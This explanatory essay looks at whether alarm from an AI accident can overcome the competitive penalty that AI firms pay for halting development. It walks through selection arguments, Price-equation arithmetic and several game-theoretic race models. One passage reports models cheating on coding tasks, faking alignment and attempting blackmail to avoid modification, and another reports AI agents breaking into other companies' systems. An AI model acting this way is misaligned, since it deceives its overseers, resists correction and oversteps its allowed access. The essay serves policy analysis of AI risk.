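# Shared alarm after an AI accident and the competitive penalty for stopping

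## The selection argument and its assumption about willingness to stop

Selection against stopping is the process by which AI developers that halt their systems lose market share to those that do not, so the remaining firms are less and less willing to halt. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, and people who worry about advanced AI use it to explain why one company's good intentions may protect nobody. Halting can mean switching off a system already in use or suspending the training or testing of a new one. Either way, the firm gives up revenue or research time that its rivals keep.

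The more willing a firm is to stop, the less danger it has to perceive before it halts. The selection argument treats this willingness as a fixed trait of each firm. Accidents cast doubt on that assumption, because a frightening failure at one company may raise the perceived danger at all of them at about the same time, with each knowing that the others feel it too. If this shared alarm makes every firm halt, none of them falls behind by halting. But if one firm is less alarmed than the rest and carries on, it gains an advantage over those that halt.

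### How the argument runs

The argument assumes that some developers would halt at a level of danger that others would accept. Halting slows a firm's growth because customers go elsewhere and research stands still, so the firms that halt end up with a smaller share of the field. Investors and newcomers copy whoever is growing, which also spreads the practices of firms unwilling to halt. After a few rounds of this, the typical AI system belongs to a firm that would not switch it off, even if no firm ever decided to care less about safety.

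Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, put this reasoning in Darwinian terms. He argued that natural selection can operate without genes as long as there is variation (individuals differ in some trait), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others, partly because of the trait). He applied these conditions mainly to AI systems and only in passing to the companies that run them. In one example, an AI that is easy to deactivate competes with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. People switch off the first far more often, so the second persists. In this argument, competition between companies creates the pressure, because those that refuse to hand work over to AI lose out to those that agree.

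For historical evidence, Hendrycks pointed to the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems whose workings even their makers do not fully understand. This is a fair example of competition leading developers to give up a safety property for performance, but it does not show a firm shrinking because it halted.

A race can also make firms less cautious without eliminating any of them. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and each team reduces its own precautions in response to the others.

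In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, made a version of the argument about itself. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described how far the company had handed AI research over to its model, Claude, and asked what should follow if AI systems begin to design their successors. Favaro and Clark thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in the lead.

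Favaro and Clark proposed building the means for a pause that several well-resourced developers, in several countries, would enter under the same conditions. Each developer would have to be able to check that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to specify in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead.

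This belief is convenient for a front-runner. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to sell shares to the public at the time. The programmer Jeremy Howard, whose reply Willison (2026) reproduced, thought that the leader could do a good deal alone. If the lab with the top-ranked model let everyone else use it but kept it out of its own frontier research, Howard argued, the frontier would by definition not advance. (Howard did not want a slowdown, but was arguing that Anthropic's conduct did not match its stated worry.) However, a second lab, helped by the top model, would sooner or later overtake the first, and the frontier would then advance. To stop it there, the new leader would have to accept the same restraint, and so would the one after that, so Howard's rule only postpones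 the need for rivals to agree.

### The Price equation and four firms

Hendrycks rested the general claim on the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory for how the average of a trait changes over time. To apply it here, score each firm 1 if it would halt at the level of danger it now perceives, and 0 if it would not. Call the score *z*, and call the factor by which the firm grows in a year *w*. Weight every average by the firms' shares of the field. Then:

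change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + average of (*w* × change in the firm's own *z*) / average *w*

The first term, selection, depends on Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of growth and willingness. When willing firms grow more slowly than the others, this covariance is negative and average willingness falls in proportion to it. The second term covers firms that change their minds. The selection argument, in its plain form, sets this term to zero.

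In a simple example, four firms each hold 25% of the field and normally grow by 50% a year. Three of them halt and stay at their old size, while the fourth carries on. After one year the fourth firm has grown from 25 units to 37.5, out of a total of 112.5, and holds 33%. After three years it holds 53%. In the equation, average willingness starts at 0.75, the covariance is about −0.094 and the average growth factor is 1.125, so average willingness drops by 0.083 in the first year, to 0.67. No firm has become less willing to stop, but the average falls because the unwilling firm now makes up more of the field.

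The selection term disappears in two situations. One is that all the firms become equally willing, since a trait on which nobody differs cannot vary together with anything. If all four halt, the shares stay at 25% each for as long as the halt lasts. The other is that halting stops costing growth, for instance because a regulator grounds everyone, or because customers desert the firm that carries on. Partial and temporary halts fall in between, as the fourth firm's share shows:

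| What the four firms do | Fourth firm's share after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three halt, the fourth carries on | 33% | 53% |
| All four halt | 25% | 25% |
| Three halt for three months, then resume | 27% | 27% |
| All halt; the fourth resumes after six months, the others after a year | 29% | 29% |

These figures assume that the fourth firm only keeps up its normal growth. If it also takes customers the others have stopped serving, it gains share faster. Still, the cautious firms together lose about two points of share in a three-month halt, which isn't enough to eliminate them. They don't regain those points once everyone grows at the same rate again, and they would lose a little more after a second alarm of the same kind.

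### What an accident does to the argument

The objection is that the second term of the equation is not zero. Suppose that during the first year an accident persuades the fourth firm, which by then holds a third of the field, to halt too. Average willingness to stop immediately rises by 0.33. Selection alone would take about three and a half years to lower the average by the same amount, starting from 0.75. In Hendrycks's terms, the accident breaks retention, because the firm's willingness to stop no longer carries over from one year to the next.

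There is some reason to expect this of firms in particular. Hendrycks stressed that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the time elapsed, and that AI systems may pass through very many generations in a short time. Companies do not turn over that quickly. A handful of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) compete over a few years, under chief executives who read the same news. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

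Hendrycks allows for this in the paper's conclusion. He notes that in biology an external danger can push individuals to set aside their differences, and he urges developers to treat AI as that kind of danger. In his view, coordination on a large enough scale could "thwart natural selection" altogether.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts went further in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace set out the familiar worry that criticism mostly restrains the friendliest and most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first", and then argued that people overrate the economic forces behind technology. Human cloning would plausibly make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and Grace knew of no explicit agreement among them. The whole world also coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because nearly everyone can see that it is a bad idea.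 If companies came to see building unsafe AI the same way, there would be no reckless ones left to gain when the careful ones stopped.

The reply is that an accident changes willingness to stop unevenly, or only temporarily. Before an accident, when no firm perceives much danger, none halts, and the cautious firm grows as fast as the reckless one. Differences in willingness to stop therefore have no effect on growth, and the covariance between the two is zero. Suppose three of the four firms would halt at a perceived 5% chance of catastrophe and the fourth only at 20%, and an accident raises every firm's estimate from 1% to 10%. The three halt and the fourth does not, so selection against stopping begins even though all four firms share the alarm equally. To prevent this, the alarm would have to raise even the least willing firm's estimate past its threshold, or lower the threshold itself.

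The alarm's brevity also matters because fear fades at different speeds in different companies. The last row of the table shows what the first company to recover can gain from a six-month head start.

### Belief about danger and expectation about rivals

So far each firm has considered only the danger, but real firms also consider their rivals. An accident can change both a firm's belief about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe if work continues and its expectation of what rivals will do if it halts. Either can change without the other. If a firm discovers a terrifying fault in its own laboratory and keeps quiet about it, its belief about the danger changes, but its rivals carry on as before. A law that binds all developers changes what each expects of the others, even if nobody is any more afraid.

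Believing that sand is harmful is enough to keep a person from eating it, because the harm falls on whoever eats it. A catastrophe from AI might harm everyone, whichever company causes it, so a firm that stops alone would give up its growth and still be exposed to the danger from its rivals. Its willingness to stop is therefore better described by two thresholds, one that applies if its rivals continue and a much lower one that applies if they stop too.

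Leading developers had described their position in similar terms before the accidents of 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he replied, "I think so." In another session, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

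Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed about the slower pace, which is a weaker measure than a pause. When the moderator suggested that Anthropic could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Yet he was "very confident" that the two men could work things out between themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. Amodei therefore had quite different expectations of two rivals while holding the same belief about the danger.

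Remarks like these are weak evidence of willingness to stop, since nobody on the stage expected to have to honour them. They also don't show which of two problems the firms face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by carrying on no matter what the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stop. A firm in that position can sincerely call for a general pause and still cheat once it begins. In a coordination problem, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others do. Favaro and Clark placed Anthropic in the second situation when they wrote that the company would expect to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Their fear of secret training runs suggests that they were less sure about the other developers.

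Whether firms face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem may depend on the level of danger. In a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026), a firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but at high risk it stops only if its rival stops. An accident that raises the perceived risk enough could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

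That would be progress, but it would not stop anyone by itself. In a version of the four-firm example where the firms are identical, each halts at a perceived risk of 5% if the others halt, and at 40% if they do not. An accident raises every firm's estimate to 10%. All four then halt if each expects the others to, and no firm's share changes. If each expects the others to carry on, all four carry on, even though they are just as frightened. Selection removes nobody in that second case, because no firm halts alone. The prospect of the competitive penalty is enough to keep them all going, and an outsider who saw four firms racing might wrongly conclude that none of them was willing to stop.

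Most of the remedies proposed in the summer of 2026 addressed this expectation. Anthropic wanted developers to be able to verify one another's pauses. OpenAI said, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, staff from several rival companies asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

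## Whether greater fear of disaster makes rivals stop: three models

Whether shared fear of a disaster makes rivals stop depends on what each expects to gain by stopping. Three formal models from December 2025 to September 2026 treat that gain differently. In a model by Tan, rivals race just as hard when the disaster they fear becomes ten times worse. In two models by Fudenberg and Koh, enough shared fear gives rivals a reason to stop or slow down together, although they may fail to act on it.

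All three models have two competitors and a disaster that hits both, whichever causes it. They differ in what happens to the danger when one competitor holds back.

### A race in which the fear cancels out

Tan modelled two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the model and builds on it. The race ends as soon as one side deploys. That side, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π its system turns out to be safe and is worth *V*, of which the other side, the follower, receives a share *S*. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe, and each side suffers a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

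leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A side wants to go first when the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, and this is positive once *V* exceeds:

race threshold = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

The size of the disaster doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect the value at which deploying breaks even for the leader, which is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Between the two values, each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

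Take a deployment cost of 1, a winner who takes everything (*S* = 0) and a system with an even chance of being safe:

| | Race threshold | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10, 50% chance of safety | 2 | 12 |
| Loss of 100, 50% chance of safety | 2 | 102 |
| Loss of 10, 25% chance of safety | 4 | 34 |

When the loss rises from 10 to 100, the rivals still start racing at a value of 2, but deploying now makes sense only once the value reaches 102, so greater fear widens the range in which they race against their own interest. Kapelko worked out how large the loss must be for such a range to exist. Any loss above zero is enough if the winner takes everything, and if the follower gets a quarter of the value, the loss in this example must be greater than 1, which is still far smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

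Tan applied the result to warning shots, such as a trading system that sets off a worldwide financial crash or a grid-balancing model that cuts the power to hospitals. Such an event may persuade both sides that the eventual disaster would be worse than they had thought, which raises *D*. But *D* has no effect on the race threshold, so Tan expects little to change unless the event is bad enough to make governments alter the payoffs themselves.

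A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a side gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 45%. Deploying first then has the added benefit of replacing a more dangerous system with a less dangerous one, and this benefit grows with the size of the disaster. The race threshold falls from 2 to 1 if the loss is 10, and to zero if the loss is 20, at which point this side would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying.

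The table's last row shows a limit to Tan's conclusion. An accident may change how likely people think a disaster is, as well as how bad they think it would be. If both sides lower their estimated chance of safety from 50% to 25%, the race threshold doubles, because an unsafe system also destroys the prize. This kind of fear delays the race, but by much less than it raises the break-even value.

### Making the leader pay more than the follower

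The loss cancels only if both sides bear it equally. If the leader alone must pay a further sum when its system proves unsafe, that sum does not cancel, and the race threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − π) × private loss) / ((1 − 2*S*)π). In the running example, a private loss of 10 raises the threshold from 2 to 12, which is the value at which deploying would break even if there were no private loss.

Tan's later revision of the paper set a stricter target. A planner who cared about both sides would count the loss of 10 twice and wait until the system was worth 22. The leader would wait that long only if its private loss were 20, twice what each side loses in the disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much collateral against global ruin, and that nobody would be left to collect it. The leader would therefore have to pay into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying,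 and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

Sharing the prize also helps because rivals then have less to fear from finishing second. In the example, giving the follower about 45% of the prize also raises the race threshold to 22, and an even split removes the incentive to be first.

Somebody must have the power to impose these measures, and Kapelko points out that nobody has that power over rival states. Companies under a single government are easier to bind. In Tan's model, an accident might affect these companies mainly by leading to a new liability law, even if fear alone did not change their behaviour.

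### Racing until the danger outgrows the profit

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a danger that grows gradually. Two firms develop their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing its technology, disaster can strike at a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it strikes given that it hasn't yet. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the hazard is zero and they keep earning from what they have built.

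Suppose that another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profit by 2% and carries a 1% chance of ending it. If its rival has stopped, the firm should continue, since it gains 2% of its future and risks 1% of it. If the chance of disaster is 3%, it should stop. In general, a firm whose rival has stopped should stop too when:

proportional gain in profit from scaling ≤ hazard rate

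The firm fears only for its own profits, and even that fear can be enough to stop it. Unlike Tan's model, this one leaves out the size of the disaster for the rest of the world.

Fudenberg and Koh worked through a contest in which firms share a growing prize according to how advanced they are. When two firms are level, each gains 80% in profit per unit of technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each further unit. The formulas imply that the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units. If an accident doubles the hazard that both firms perceive at every level of technology, the range drops to between 0.9 and 1.7 units, so shared alarm roughly halves how far the race goes.

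The rule also explains why high risk turns competition into a coordination problem. Once the hazard rate exceeds the gain, a firm would like to stop, but stopping removes the danger only if its rival stops too. If the rival continues, the firm still faces the risk of disaster and also loses profit.

This problem disappears when each firm can see immediately what the other does. Suppose the hazard has grown larger than the gain and one firm stops. The other firm is now the only source of danger and can remove that danger by stopping too, so it does. The first firm can predict this, so it is willing to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh proved that with immediate observation, the race never continues past the point where the hazard exceeds the gain in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no firm gains by changing its strategy alone).

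### Slow news and mistrust

In reality a firm may not find out immediately that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps developing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is too long, stopping first isn't worth it, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. The firms could still coordinate on stopping together, but this isn't guaranteed.

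In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, if the unit of time is read as a year, stopping first is worthwhile for a firm as long as its rival finds out within 15 years on average. The example uses a discount rate of 10% and assumes that disaster arrives after one year on average if the race continues. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers it at 25%. If both firms stop at once, each has a future worth 10 times its current annual profit, compared with 1.2 times if both race on and 0.7 times for a firm that stops while its rival never does. A joint stop is worth so much more than the race that a delay of a few months between a halt and its discovery would hardly matter.

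Firms would still delay stopping, because the one that stops second has a slightly better product when the race ends. Both may therefore continue past the point where they should have stopped, each hoping the other will stop first. The faster the news travels, the less a firm gains by holding out, and the shorter the delay.

Mistrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next assumed that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the danger. A rival that simply doesn't believe in the danger would behave in the same way, so the chance that a rival is willing to stop can serve as a measure of trust. If news takes two years on average in the same example, the model has three zones:

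| Chance each firm gives the other of being willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or race forever; both are equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

In the middle zone, a firm is ready to stop at an agreed moment but not to stop first. In the high zone, it would stop first if it thought its rival was likely to hold out forever. This limits the chance that two willing firms end up in an endless race to at most about 4% when trust is at 50%.

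These zones shift with the hazard rate. At 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone disappears and the formulas put the boundary at 38%, below which every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Greater danger lowers the trust that firms need, because a firm loses less by stopping in vain when the race is likely to end badly anyway.

However, the same accident can reduce trust. Suppose two firms begin with a hazard rate of 0.6 and 40% trust, so that stopping immediately is an equilibrium. An accident then raises the perceived hazard to 1, but each firm also hears the other dismiss the accident in public, and trust falls to 5%. Both firms are then certain to race, although they are more afraid.

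Better monitoring generally helps rivals stop, but Fudenberg and Koh found an exception. When two firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting. In their example, when trust is around 8%, a modest improvement in monitoring makes the joint stop collapse for this reason, and only a much larger improvement makes stopping first worthwhile. The range is narrow, but the result suggests that an agreement to halt needs some way to prevent both parties from waiting for proof.

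### When the danger remains after a halt

So far, stopping has removed the danger. An accident might instead convince developers that the models they have already released are dangerous, and that halting research won't change this. Fudenberg and Koh sketched this case at the end of *Racing to Ruin*, and greater fear can then have the opposite effect. Since the firm lives with the existing hazard either way, it considers only how much further development would add. It stops if:

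proportional gain in profit ≤ increase in hazard rate / (discount rate + hazard rate)

Suppose further development raises profit by 10% and adds three percentage points to the hazard, with a discount rate of 10%. At an existing hazard of 10%, the right-hand side is 15%, which is more than the profit gain, so the firm stops. At an existing hazard of 30%, it is 7.5%, which is less than the gain, so the firm continues. The firm's future is already so uncertain that it has little left to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. An accident might therefore slow a race if it makes further scaling look dangerous, but speed it up if it makes the present situation look hopeless.

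The assumption that a halt is permanent also fits AI badly, since developers who pause usually intend to resume. When halts are reversible, a firm can threaten to restart if a rival misbehaves. That threat could support an early stop, but it could also keep a race going after permanent halts would have ended it.

### Slowing to the pace of safety work

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped the permanent halt and let each firm choose its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a full race. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's technology is no further along than safety research. Once it is further along, a disaster is possible, even during a pause, until safety research catches up. Pacing in this model means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

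Fudenberg and Koh summarised the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the safety line worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, divide its possible values into three regions. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.

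For illustration, let α be 8% a year, β 4% and *g* one half:

| Effective hazard per year | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing is an equilibrium; lasting joint pacing is not |
| 2% to 4% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 4% | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing whatever happens is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Their profits grow by a net 4% a year if they race and 2% if they pace, so avoiding a hazard below 2% isn't worth the lost growth, even if the firms trust each other completely. The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival always races. The leader can slow to the speed of safety research while the rival catches up, which gives it a period without danger, but it gives up half of the 8% growth from its own development. Above a hazard of 4%, that period is worth the lost growth, so always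 racing is no longer the best response, even to a rival that always races.

In this model, an accident that raises both firms' estimate of the hazard from 1% to 3% makes pacing possible but does not by itself cause it. If the accident raises the estimate to 5%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Progress in safety research has a similar effect. If it lets pacing firms move at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs drop to 1% and 2%.

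In the middle region, even a small penalty for slowing down alone can be enough to keep a firm racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Two firms that start level and pace together are about 16% better off than if they race. The leader would give up its lead if the rival then joined it in pacing, but not if the rival will race regardless.

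Pacing also has to begin before technology gets too far ahead of safety, because during a long pause firms give up growth while the existing danger continues. With the illustrative figures and a constant hazard of 3%, two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause for more than about two and a half years. At 5%, they would accept a pause of nearly six years. A frightening accident therefore makes firms willing to wait longer, but if it comes late enough, even frightened firms may decide that safety research would take too long to catch up.

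### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represented this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only what a firm has deployed, so a firm that secretly abandons a pacing agreement can race for the length of the lag before anyone notices. By then it has a lead that the rival can't erase by racing in response.

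A lag matters only when the hazard is in the middle region, where firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the low region pacing fails even without a lag, and in the high region it survives any lag. With the illustrative figures and a constant hazard, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about eight years at a hazard of 3%, but only a little over one year at 2.2%. In an industry where all the rates are ten times as high, these limits shrink in proportion, to about ten months and seven weeks.

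Secrecy therefore does the most harm when alarm is only just sufficient for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator of frontier models, such as METR, work inside the company. They also assume that undeployed models create no danger, which is too optimistic because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during an internal test in July 2026. If secret development is dangerous in itself, a firm tempted to race in private has another reason for caution, but its rivals face a danger they can't see.

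### Why the models disagree

Tan's race threshold compares finishing first with finishing second. In either case somebody deploys, so the follower suffers the disaster whatever it does. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models allow another outcome, in which one firm's restraint leads the other to hold back too and the danger goes away.

Tan's own payoffs show how much this matters. In the running example, suppose the system is worth 6 and the loss is 10, which falls inside the suicide region. The side that deploys first expects −3 and the other expects −5. If neither deploys, both get zero for the time being. Each side will try to deploy first if it expects its rival to deploy, because −3 is better than −5, but will wait if it can count on its rival to wait, because zero is better than −3. So the two sides face a coordination problem. The size of the disaster also matters again, because with a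 loss of 2 the leader would expect +1 and would deploy even if its rival waited.

Tan doubts that rivals could ever count on each other, and argues that voluntary pause agreements fail because they don't change the payoffs. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan said that Washington and Beijing may both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Tan accepts that a leader would stop racing if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was a long way from being able to deploy. But Tan worries that a country might rush out an unsafe system if it learns its rival is about to deploy, and that no amount of monitoring would prevent this while the winner still takes everything.

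Which view applies depends on whether first place is decisive. If a single deployment settles the contest for good, a side that waits may never get a chance to respond, and Tan's comparison is the right one. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is better suited to companies releasing one AI model after another, because each company can see most of what the others do and change course, and one that falls behind still has something to sell. Their analysis may become less suitable as AI approaches the point where one more step could give a permanent advantage.

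Other researchers have found both patterns using different assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, modelled two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their systems as safe as possible. Each state's choice affects the danger, so the size of the catastrophe affects its decision. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they may prefer a joint pause but still race because neither trusts the other.

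### When only one firm is frightened

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree on the hazard, so neither of their papers covers an accident that frightens one firm more than the other. The following figures illustrate how their reasoning might extend to that case, but they are not results from either paper.

Two firms, A and B, can each raise their profit at a rate of 20% a year by scaling. Each firm's progress lowers the other's profit at 10% a year, and the discount rate is 15%. After an accident, A puts the hazard at 30% a year, while B puts it at 10%. Using the rule from *Racing to Ruin*, in which the danger ends when both stop, each firm values its future as follows, in multiples of its current annual profit:

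| | A, which sees a 30% hazard | B, which sees a 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| It carries on and the other stops | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Both firms carry on | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| It stops and the other carries on | 1.8 | 2.9 |

A would stop if B did, because stopping would then be worth 6.7 to A and carrying on only 4.0. But B will carry on whatever A does, because the gain from scaling is larger than the risk B sees in it. If A understands this, it will carry on too, since that is worth 2.9 and stopping alone is worth 1.8. The accident has tripled A's estimate of the danger without changing what either firm does. Even if A's estimate doubled to 60%, A would still prefer carrying on to stopping alone. But a rise in B's estimate from 10% to just above 20% would be enough to make each firm want to stop if the other did.

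If A stops anyway, out of conscience or because its own government insists, B values its future at 20 instead of 6.7. A, which took the accident seriously, bears the competitive penalty described in the four-firm example.

A large lead could change A's choice. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a front-runner may pause even though its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway and its own haste causes much of the danger. The rival sees a chance to overtake and speeds up. This can happen even when both consider a catastrophe equally bad.

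## Why an accident might not alarm every developer

Two developers can form very different estimates of the danger after the same accident, like firms A and B in the last example. One may decide that the accident has little to do with its own systems, or may start from such a low estimate that even a large increase leaves it unconcerned. A developer may also accept the danger and speed up anyway, because the accident shows how far ahead a rival is or because the rival has not slowed down.

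### Blaming the accident on something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), expect people to misread an AI disaster. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't first make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down, so any disaster people survived to learn from would come from a much weaker system.

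*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick, and so treat this also as a reason to go faster.

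Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that earlier warning signs had led to little change. Models had cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their trainers' goals and, in laboratory tests, tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification. The response had been "a collective shrug". Each incident was easy to discount because it happened rarely and under contrived conditions, and by the time a slightly worse one came along, such behavior was no longer news.

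AI developers often can't explain what went wrong in an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation next to a leaky coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI developers merely retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. If nobody can establish the cause of an accident, a rival can blame another company's methods and not the technology.

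To alarm developers generally, an accident has to come early enough for them to act on it, disrupt people's lives, happen suddenly, surprise those who had dismissed the danger, and leave little doubt that AI caused it. It also has to turn people against further development instead of persuading them that they need better AI for protection. A pandemic started by a terrorist with AI's help would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus may carry no trace of the software used to design it.

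A cyberattack on an essential service might be a clearer warning. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers panic-bought petrol, and the White House stepped in. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but the outage lasted only a few hours and drew little attention outside the security world. If AI agents carried out an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline, investigators might recognise them by their speed. But people have expected such attacks for years, and many would see AI as the best defence against the next one.

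A disaster may lead to a strong response even if people misread it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them had prepared for it. Such a ban would bind every developer, including those that saw no connection between the disaster and their own work. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a missed opportunity, because it didn't lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory accident.

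That indifference did not last through 2026. OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-in that July, and in September an online panic followed when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, drew over 110 million views. Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

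However, a post like this is news mainly to the public, lawmakers and investors, because developers had known of these estimates for years. Public alarm can therefore change what developers expect governments to do, even if it doesn't change their own view of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective mandates. Experts in the study thought that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would be about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress.

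### How far sceptics expect to move

Developers' existing views about AI matter as well as how they interpret the accident. In April and May 2023, the same institute asked people who disagreed about AI how various events would change their minds. For this study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and two specialists. All 11 had previously put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

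For eight weeks, the sceptical and concerned participants read background material, argued on an online forum and talked to members of the other group in one-to-one calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's March 2024 summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

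Participants also estimated the chance of such a catastrophe on the assumption that a particular event had happened by 2030. The researchers calculated the matching figures for a world without the event from the participants' other answers. The medians were:

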